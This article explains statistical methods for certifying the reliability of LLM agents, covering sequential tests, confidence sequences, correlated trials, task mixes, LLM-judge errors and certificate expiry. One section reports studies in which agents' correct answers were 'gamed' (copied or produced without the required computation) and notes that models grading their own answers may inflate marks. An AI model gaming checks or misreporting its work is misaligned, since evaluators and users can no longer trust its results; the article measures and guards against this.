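When a system is modified, evaluators must decide which old trials still count. Bhardwaj defines an agent by its prompt, its tools, its language model (including the version and settings) and the logic that controls its steps. By that definition, changing any of these creates a new agent, and the old trials tested a different one. But if evaluators discard old trials after every change, a developer can remove past failures by rewording one line of the prompt.

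Safety engineers face this problem when they fix a fault and restart a failure-free test. Suppose the fixes do nothing and the system's reliability stays at 0.95. If the count restarts after every failure, the system will still reach 58 straight passes, after about 372 trials on average.

A compromise is to give old trials partial weight. Suppose the previous version passed 96 of 100 trials and the new one passes 99 of 100. The clearance probability is 0.964 if the old trials are ignored, 0.947 if each counts as half a trial, and 0.939 if they count in full. Because the verdict here depends on the weight, the evaluator should choose it based on what changed between versions, before seeing the new results.

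A system can also change without the developer's knowledge. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without notice. Pooling trials from both days would mix two systems, so each trial's record should include the model version.

### Fixed plans and stricter looks

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of trials and the pass mark in advance and decide only after all the trials are done. This keeps the error rate at its planned level but wastes trials on systems that are clearly good. Rouder, who recommends early stopping, also suggests stating the stopping rule before collecting data.

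An evaluator who wants to look at the results early can compensate by raising the required probability. The table compares four plans with a threshold of 0.95. In the plans with three looks, the system qualifies if it has no failures at the first look, at most one at the second, or at most two at the third.

| Required probability | Looks at trial | False certification at θ = 0.95 | Chance of passing at θ = 0.99 | Average trials at θ = 0.99 |
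|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, one look | 123 (two failures allowed) | 5.1% | 87% | 123 |
| 0.95 at every look | 58, 92, 123 | 9.7% | 90% | 80 |
| 0.975 at every look | 71, 109, 141 | 5.1% | 86% | 99 |
| 0.99, then 0.975, then 0.958 | 89, 109, 128 | 5.0% | 87% | 106 |

Raising the required probability to 0.975 at every look brings the error rate back to that of a single test. This requires 13 to 18 extra trials at each look, but a good system still needs fewer trials on average than under the fixed plan. A rule that is strictest at the first look adds only five trials to the longest possible test.

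These plans fix the number of looks. *BARS* (2026) allows any number by giving look t a share of the permitted error equal to 6/(π²t²). The shares add up to 1 over an endless series of looks. With a 5% limit, the required probability rises from about 0.97 at the first look to about 0.9997 at the tenth.

### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), developed by Abraham Wald, lets an evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator chooses an unacceptable success probability, say 0.95, and a good one, say 0.99, and keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are under each.

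1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. Each pass multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
3. The evaluator certifies the system if the ratio reaches 20 and refuses it if the ratio falls to 0.1. Otherwise testing continues.

For a system at 0.95, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the ratio does not grow on average. A nonnegative quantity whose average stays at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For a less reliable system, the average multiplier is below 1, so the 5% limit covers every unsound system. The same argument applied to the inverse ratio limits the chance of refusing a system at 0.99 to 10%. De Heide and Grünwald name Wald's test as one of the few classical tests that keep their error rate under early stopping.

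Under this test, a system needs 73 straight passes, compared with 58 if the results are checked only once, after a fixed number of trials. But the test can stop early to either accept or reject the system. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 100 trials for a system with a reliability of 0.99, while a fixed-length test needs 152 trials to accept such a system at least 90% of the time.

The savings from early stopping depend on the system. Bhardwaj calculates that a fixed test needs about 100 trials per scenario to detect a drop of 10 percentage points. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj expects the sequential probability ratio test to cut the number of trials by about half. His experiments report a 78% cut, but the agents tested passed every trial, which makes it easy to stop early.

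When the test is aimed at 0.99, the ratio tends to fall for a system below about 0.975, so a system at 0.97 will usually be refused even though it meets the requirement. An evaluator who wants to certify such systems has to aim at a lower value, which makes the test longer.

### Bounds valid at every sample size

A confidence sequence does not require the evaluator to choose a target. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only at a sample size chosen in advance. If an evaluator calculates a 95% lower bound after every trial, each bound has at least a 95% chance of being correct, but the chance that all of them are correct is lower. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs intervals that have at least the stated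 chance of all being correct at once. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as whether "for all sample sizes" goes inside or outside the probability statement. With these intervals, the evaluator can certify as soon as the lower bound exceeds the threshold, or keep testing for any reason.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, build such a bound as part of a method for certifying which answer an LLM gives most often (though not whether that answer is correct). The idea is easiest to follow as a series of bets:

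1. For each candidate value q, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the success probability is above q.
2. With a stake of λ, each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(1 − q) and each failure multiplies it by 1 − λq.
3. If the success probability is q or lower, the bets have no advantage. The gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.
4. The 95% lower bound is the highest q against which the gambler has reached $20.

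The best stake depends on the unknown θ, so Ota and colleagues divide the starting money among several stakes. The SPRT above is equivalent to using a single stake of 0.842 against q = 0.95.

Dividing the gambler's dollar among different stakes makes the test depend less on a guess about θ, but it takes more trials. The table gives the number of trials needed at a threshold of 0.95. Its last column is for a dollar spread evenly over all the permitted stakes.

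| Failures | One fixed look | SPRT aimed at 0.99 | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 73 | 88 |
| 1 | 92 | 113 | 134 |
| 2 | 123 | 153 | 174 |

Allowing early stopping makes intervals wider, but for large samples the widening factor grows slowly with the number of trials, n. *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation* (2024) reports that with the usual methods this factor grows like √(log log n). That expression increases by only about a third between 100 trials and a million.

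The width of the intervals also depends on how they are calculated. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) compares several methods on simulated data with a success probability of 0.1, which have the same variance as data from a system that passes 90% of trials. From about 20 observations on, a method that estimated the variance gave narrower intervals than one based on Hoeffding's inequality.

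An evaluator may need far fewer trials if the certificate covers only a fixed list of tasks, each run once. Each result then also leaves one fewer task whose outcome is unknown. In an example from *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the confidence sequences were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most of the 1,000 balls were green.

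## Dependent trials, unrepresentative tasks and grading errors

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, that the tasks come from the right distribution, that every trial is graded correctly, and that the evaluator tested the same system that people use. If one of these assumptions is wrong, running more trials can make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer.

### Repeated runs of the same task

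Suppose an evaluator has only 100 tasks and runs the system ten times on each, and the system passes 820 of the 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the clearance probability at a threshold of 0.80 would be 0.94. But a system that can't do a task will probably fail it all ten times, so the repeated failures add little information beyond the first.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the results of two runs on the same task. If every task is equally hard, ρ is 0. If the system always passes some tasks and always fails the others, ρ is 1, and ten runs of a task give no more information than one. In general, ρ is the variance in success probability across tasks, divided by θ(1 − θ).

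One run has a variance of θ(1 − θ). The number of passes in k runs of a task has k of these variances, plus k(k − 1) covariances of ρθ(1 − θ) each:

kθ(1 − θ) + k(k − 1)ρθ(1 − θ) = kθ(1 − θ) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With independent runs, the variance would be kθ(1 − θ). Correlation ρ between runs multiplies it by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information about θ.

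With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent trials. Dividing the passes and failures by 5.5 gives a posterior of roughly Beta(150.1, 33.7) and a clearance probability of about 0.73. An evaluator who ignores the dependence between runs and uses the normal pass mark of 821 would certify a system exactly at the threshold about a quarter of the time, instead of 5%. To keep that rate at 5%, the pass mark should be about 850.

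Repeating the same tasks adds little to the effective sample size. With 100 tasks and a within-task correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 with one run per task, 182 with ten and 198 with a hundred, and it can never exceed 200. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would give an effective sample size of 1,000.

The evaluator can estimate ρ from the repeated runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so ρ was 0.143/0.183, or 0.78. The design effect is about 4.1, so the 435 runs give about as much information as 105 independent trials. These scores include partial credit, but the pass counts give a similar ρ. The agent passed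 12 tasks in all five runs, 12 in some runs and 63 in none.

Repeated attempts at a coding task can be even more strongly dependent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 257 short Python problems. It solved 47.1% with one attempt and 49.4% when at least one of three attempts had to succeed. Three independent attempts would have solved about 85%.

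In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) treats each run of a prompt as an independent trial. The study's design includes 100 runs of each of about 225 safety prompts at temperature 0, where a model's answers vary least. For a claim about new prompts, those roughly 22,500 runs would be equivalent to about 450 independent trials if the correlation between results on the same prompt (ρ) were 0.5, and to fewer if the model usually gave the same answer to a repeated prompt.

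### A fixed list or new tasks

Repeats are much more useful when the certificate covers only the tasks on the list. Suppose a company needs an agent to produce the same 100 reports every week. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, and the only variation left is between runs of the same report. The variance of the observed rate is

θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ) / n

For 1,000 runs with ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so an observed rate of 82% is more than two standard errors above 80%. With a flat prior on the average, the clearance probability for these 100 reports is about 0.99. The same record gives 0.73 for new reports. The ordinary calculation gives 0.94, which is too low for these 100 reports and too high for new ones.

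A flat prior on the average pass rate is different from a uniform prior on each question. *Don't Pass@k* gives formulas for the average over a fixed list of questions and puts a uniform prior on every question by default. That adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure per question, or 200 imaginary trials in this example. The posterior mean becomes 920/1,200, or 0.767, and the clearance probability at 0.80 falls almost to zero. The adjustment leaves the order of models unchanged, so it does no harm when ranking them, which is the method's main use. To certify a system, the evaluator needs many more runs per question or a prior suited to the whole list. With 100 runs per question at the same pass rate, the posterior mean would be 0.814.

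Separate posteriors for each prompt can also reveal weaknesses that are not visible in an average. Kher and colleagues tested gpt-4o-mini on 100 harmful requests and found a 90% probability that its refusal rate was below 2% on at least one of them. An agent built on gpt-5.4-mini failed four of 15 simulated household tasks in a single run, but over repeated runs it completed two of those four at least 10 times out of 15.

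Kher and colleagues save runs by choosing the prompt that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On their two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer runs than going through the prompts in turn. The results apply only to the prompts in the set, and Kher and colleagues leave extending them to new prompts for future work.

### When a perfect record becomes suspicious

Trials on different tasks can be dependent too. An agent may carry a mistake from one task to the next through its memory, or a fault in the test environment may affect a whole afternoon of runs. The evaluator cannot measure this dependence directly from a record without failures.

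*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) adds a second unknown to the usual model, the chance that a failure follows a failure. If this equals the overall chance of failure, the trials are independent. If it is higher, failures come in bursts and passes in long runs. Before testing, the assessor states how probable each kind of dependence is, and the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with those statements.

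A simple example shows how even a small doubt about independence can matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and an assessor considers three possibilities:

- a 90% probability that θ is 0.99 and the trials are independent
- a 9% probability that θ is 0.95 and the trials are independent
- a 1% probability that θ is 0.95 and every trial in the test gives the same result

The last system passes the whole test with probability 0.95, whatever its length. After a run of straight passes, the probability that θ exceeds 0.95 is:

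| Straight passes | Clearance probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 30 | 0.959 |
| 70 | 0.974 |
| 200 | 0.927 |
| 300 | 0.823 |
| 500 | 0.384 |

The early passes mostly rule out a system that passes each trial independently with probability 0.95. But even at 0.99, the chance of 500 straight passes is only 0.7%, so a longer perfect record increasingly suggests a problem with the test. According to Salako and Zhao, the tests may be unusually easy, or the grader may be missing failures.

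They show that any prior belief in positive dependence will eventually undermine confidence in this way, unless the assessor also thinks the system might be perfect, in which case confidence levels off. For example, an assessor who starts with a 70% probability that the system is perfect and a 5% probability that the trials are positively dependent could never become more than about 93% sure that the system meets the requirement.

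A few isolated failures can give more confidence than a perfect record, because they are evidence that the trials do not all give the same result. An evaluator can also run a deliberately broken system through the same test, and if the system passes, the test has a problem.

### The operational profile

An evaluator can run 1,000 independent trials and still estimate the wrong θ if the tasks don't match real use. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs a system will receive in use its operational profile. For an LLM, this could be the shares of requests that involve coding, summarizing and answering factual questions.

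The profile can decide the verdict. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 90.9% of questions right on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions for high schools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. For a user whose tasks resemble a mixture of the two, the success probability is the weighted average:

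| Share of tasks like RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

If these accuracies are exact, GPT-4o meets an 80% threshold only for the first user, while Sonnet meets it for all three. The middle row uses the mix an evaluator gets by pooling the two question sets, so RACE-H's share depends on how many questions each benchmark contains, not on how often people ask them.

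(The size of GPT-4o's weakness is uncertain. By the paper's description of its posteriors, GPT-4o is more reliable on RACE-H than Claude Haiku 3.5, although the table of accuracies gives them 55.2% and 85.9%.)

### Combining results from different kinds of task

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability), a model that combines test results with an operational profile. The model divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains.

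1. Every subdomain has its own success probability and its own record of C passes in N trials.
2. The subdomains within a domain share a Beta prior with mean μ and strength ν, measured in imaginary trials. Given μ and ν, the posterior for a subdomain is Beta(C + μν, N − C + (1 − μ)ν).
3. The model estimates μ and ν from all the records in the domain. Different domains don't influence each other.
4. A weighted average of the subdomains gives the success probability for the domain, and a weighted average of the domains gives it for the whole system. The weights come from the operational profile.

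HIP-LLM also repeats the calculation over a range of priors for μ and ν, so it reports a range of posteriors instead of one.

The shared prior helps most when a subdomain has few trials. Suppose μ is 0.85 and ν is 20, and a subdomain has 5 passes in 10 trials. Its posterior mean is (5 + 17)/(10 + 20), or 0.73, compared with the observed pass rate of 0.50. With 500 passes in 1,000 trials, the posterior mean is 0.51.

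Borrowing evidence in this way is reasonable only if the subdomains are similar. HIP-LLM puts BoolQ and RACE-H in the same domain, but GPT-4o's accuracy differs between them by 36 percentage points. If there had been little data on RACE-H, GPT-4o's good results on BoolQ would have hidden its weakness on RACE-H. A certificate should therefore give the number of trials for each subdomain that gets substantial use.

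In simulations with known success probabilities, HIP-LLM was about as accurate as separate Beta posteriors combined with the same weights. In its experiments on real models, the weights were based on dataset sizes, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say is not suitable for deployments. A team with usage logs can do better by sampling test tasks from the logs, or by testing each kind of task separately and weighting the results by how often users ask for it.

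### The chance of a failure-free run

HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability that a system completes m future tasks without a failure, under a given operational profile. This follows the standard definition for software. If the probability θ of passing a single task is known and the tasks are independent, the probability of passing all m is θᵐ. When θ is uncertain, the evaluator averages θᵐ over the posterior.

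After n straight passes and a uniform prior, the posterior density is (n + 1)θⁿ. The average is

∫₀¹ θᵐ (n + 1)θⁿ dθ = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A model that passes 58 of 58 trials has just enough passes for the certificate at 0.95. The chance that it also passes all of the next 58 is 59/117, or about 50%.

| Future tasks | Chance that all pass after 58 of 58 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% |
| 10 | 85.5% |
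| 58 | 50.4% |
| 100 | 37.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% |

Raising the posterior mean of 0.983 to the 58th power gives only 38%, which is too low because it ignores the uncertainty in θ. Values of θ very close to 1 make long failure-free runs common, and they raise the average by more than lower values reduce it.

The formula is valid only if each task starts afresh. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore ran every test task in a new session, and they exclude agents that carry memory from one task to the next. They tried to check the effect of memory, but represented it only as an increase in BoolQ accuracy from 91.5% to 94.0% or 94.5%. This check doesn't show what happens when one failure makes the next more likely.

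### Errors in grading

Evaluators often use another LLM as a judge, because it can mark thousands of outputs cheaply. Suppose the judge passes a good output with probability g and a bad one with probability h. The rate at which it passes the system's outputs is

q = gθ + h(1 − θ)

A judge that passes 98% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones would overstate the reliability of a system whose true success probability is 76%. The judged rate would be 0.98 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.817, or about 82%. Passing bad outputs adds 7.2 percentage points, while failing good ones subtracts only 1.5.

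More trials make this worse. With 1,000 trials and a threshold of 0.80, the system at 76% would reach the usual pass mark of 821 about 38% of the time. With 10,000 trials it would almost certainly pass, because its observed rate would settle near 82%.

If the evaluator knows g and h, the correction is simple. Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − h) / (g − h)

so an observed 82% corresponds to a true 76.5%. Equivalently, the evaluator can move the threshold. A system with θ = 0.80 has a judged rate of 0.844, and its judged results must clear that value instead of 0.80.

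In practice, someone has to estimate the judge's error rates. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this with a small set of outputs that people have marked as well as the judge, and then use the judge alone on a much larger set. They work with failure rates. Let α be the highest permitted failure rate, TPR the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and FPR the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The limit on the judged failure rate becomes

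α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α

The judge above has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.02, so α = 0.20 gives α′ = 0.156, or a judged pass rate of 0.844.

The evaluator then subtracts a margin for sampling error, and certifies only if the judged failure rate is below

α′ − z√[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²TPR(1 − TPR)/B + (1 − α)²FPR(1 − FPR)/G]

Here N is the number of outputs that only the judge marks, B and G are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the human-marked set, and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of false certification. The first term under the root accounts for uncertainty from the judge-marked sample, and the other two account for uncertainty about the judge.

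The last two terms are often the larger ones. Suppose people have marked 100 outputs and found 20 bad and 80 good, and the judge has marked another 10,000. If the estimated error rates are about right, the formula gives:

| Test | Pass rate needed | True θ with about an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human marks alone | 87.0% | 87% |
| Judge catches 70% of bad outputs | 88.4% (judged) | 86% |
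| Judge catches 95% of bad outputs | 82.1% (judged) | 83% |
| Judge catches 70%, with its error rates known exactly | 85.0% (judged) | 81% |

Adding 10,000 marks from the weaker judge lowers the required θ by only about one percentage point, because the evaluator has just 20 bad outputs for estimating how often that judge misses one. The marks would be very useful if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

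Feng and colleagues found the same gap in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of model answers. Using the judge's marks made certification more powerful than using human marks alone only when the judge was good enough, and every practical method performed worse than one with perfect knowledge of the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's marks to make an estimate from human marks more precise, was more powerful than their test. They accept the lower power because their test gives explicit error rates, which an evaluator can use to decide whether to find a better judge.

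Feng and colleagues prove that their test limits false certification even with a finite sample, but the margin should still be used cautiously when the human-marked set is small. If the judge flags none of the 80 good outputs, the last term is zero, as though it were certain that the judge never flags a good output.

The judge may also make different errors on different systems, so the human-marked outputs should come from the system under test. If models help mark their own answers, as in part of HB-Eval, those that give their own answers inflated marks gain an advantage.

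### What counts as a pass

Even with perfect grading, measured reliability depends on how success is defined. Counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds is sensible when a program can check each attempt and keep a successful one, but it overstates reliability for a user who gets only one attempt.

Graders also choose whether to count a correct answer if the agent never did the work. Sediqin and colleagues searched the saved records of five agents on 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, looking for each correct value in the output of commands the agent had run and in the files it had read. They classed a run as "gamed" if a value came from neither, or if the agent had copied it where the task required a calculation.

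| Agent | Recorded passes in 97 tasks | Gamed | Remaining passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 10 | 11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 have almost the same pass rate under the benchmark's own scoring. If gamed runs count as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate falls from 21.6% to 11.3%, while Opus 5's falls by about one percentage point. The stricter count seems right for most certificates, since an answer that an agent made up or copied gives little reason to expect a correct answer on the next task.

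Sediqin and colleagues checked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gamed verdicts by hand and confirmed every one. The verdict means only that they found no computation behind the answer, not that the agent intended to cheat. The check also misses many cases. When they inserted correct answers into clean records, it caught 36 of the 38 with no source but only 2 of the 45 printed by a script.

The benchmark's recorded grades were not fully reliable either. When Sediqin and colleagues reran its grader on the saved outputs, two to nine recorded passes per agent became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes.

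They call a recorded pass trusted only if the agent also made no serious false claim about its work and its score stayed in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all the conditions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out in a computer terminal, 76 of 180 did.

These shares are not estimates of θ. An agent that passes a task three times in five has a success probability of about 0.6 on it, and discarding its three genuine passes because the other two runs failed would put that probability at zero. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of 50 repeated tasks changed band over five runs. The right response is to count every run. Recorded passes tended to score lower when repeated and recorded failures higher, as one would expect if luck played a part in both.

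### When a certificate expires

A certificate describes one system, doing one mix of tasks, under one definition of a pass. What the evaluator has to repeat after a change depends on which of these changed:

| Change | What to do with the old record |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt, tools or settings | Run new trials, and give the old ones partial weight at most |
| Mix of tasks | Reweight the results for each kind of task, and run new trials for any new kind |
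| Grader or definition of a pass | Mark the saved outputs again |

Changing a model's settings can change whether it meets a reliability threshold. Broadwater ran the same safety prompts 100 times each at several temperatures. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A certificate of at least 93% reliability could therefore be correct at temperature 0 and false at 1.0.

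New versions of a model are often better, but an evaluator can't rely on that. In the public Terminal-Bench results that Sediqin and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 19 of 66 tasks in its recorded runs and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 37. Claude Opus 5 passed 34 and Opus 5.5 passed 47. On Agents' Last Exam, though, the results of Opus 5.5 varied more from run to run than those of Opus 5.

A team that updates its agent every week can't realistically restart a full test after each change, as nuclear engineers do after each fix. The team could certify only occasional releases, or certify each update for lower-risk uses until it has enough new trials.

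A small routine check can detect a large drop in reliability if a provider changes a model without notice. Suppose a system has a true success probability of 86% and a certificate at 80%. Each week the evaluator runs 50 fresh tasks and investigates if 12 or more fail. The chance of a needless investigation is 4% in any week. If the success probability falls to 70%, the check has an 86% chance of detecting the drop the same week.

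A fall to 78% also makes the certificate false, but the weekly check would detect it only 42% of the time. Pooling several weeks of results would make detection more likely, provided the system didn't change again during those weeks. If the provider can alter the system, the certificate should therefore have an expiry date, after which the evaluator repeats the full test.
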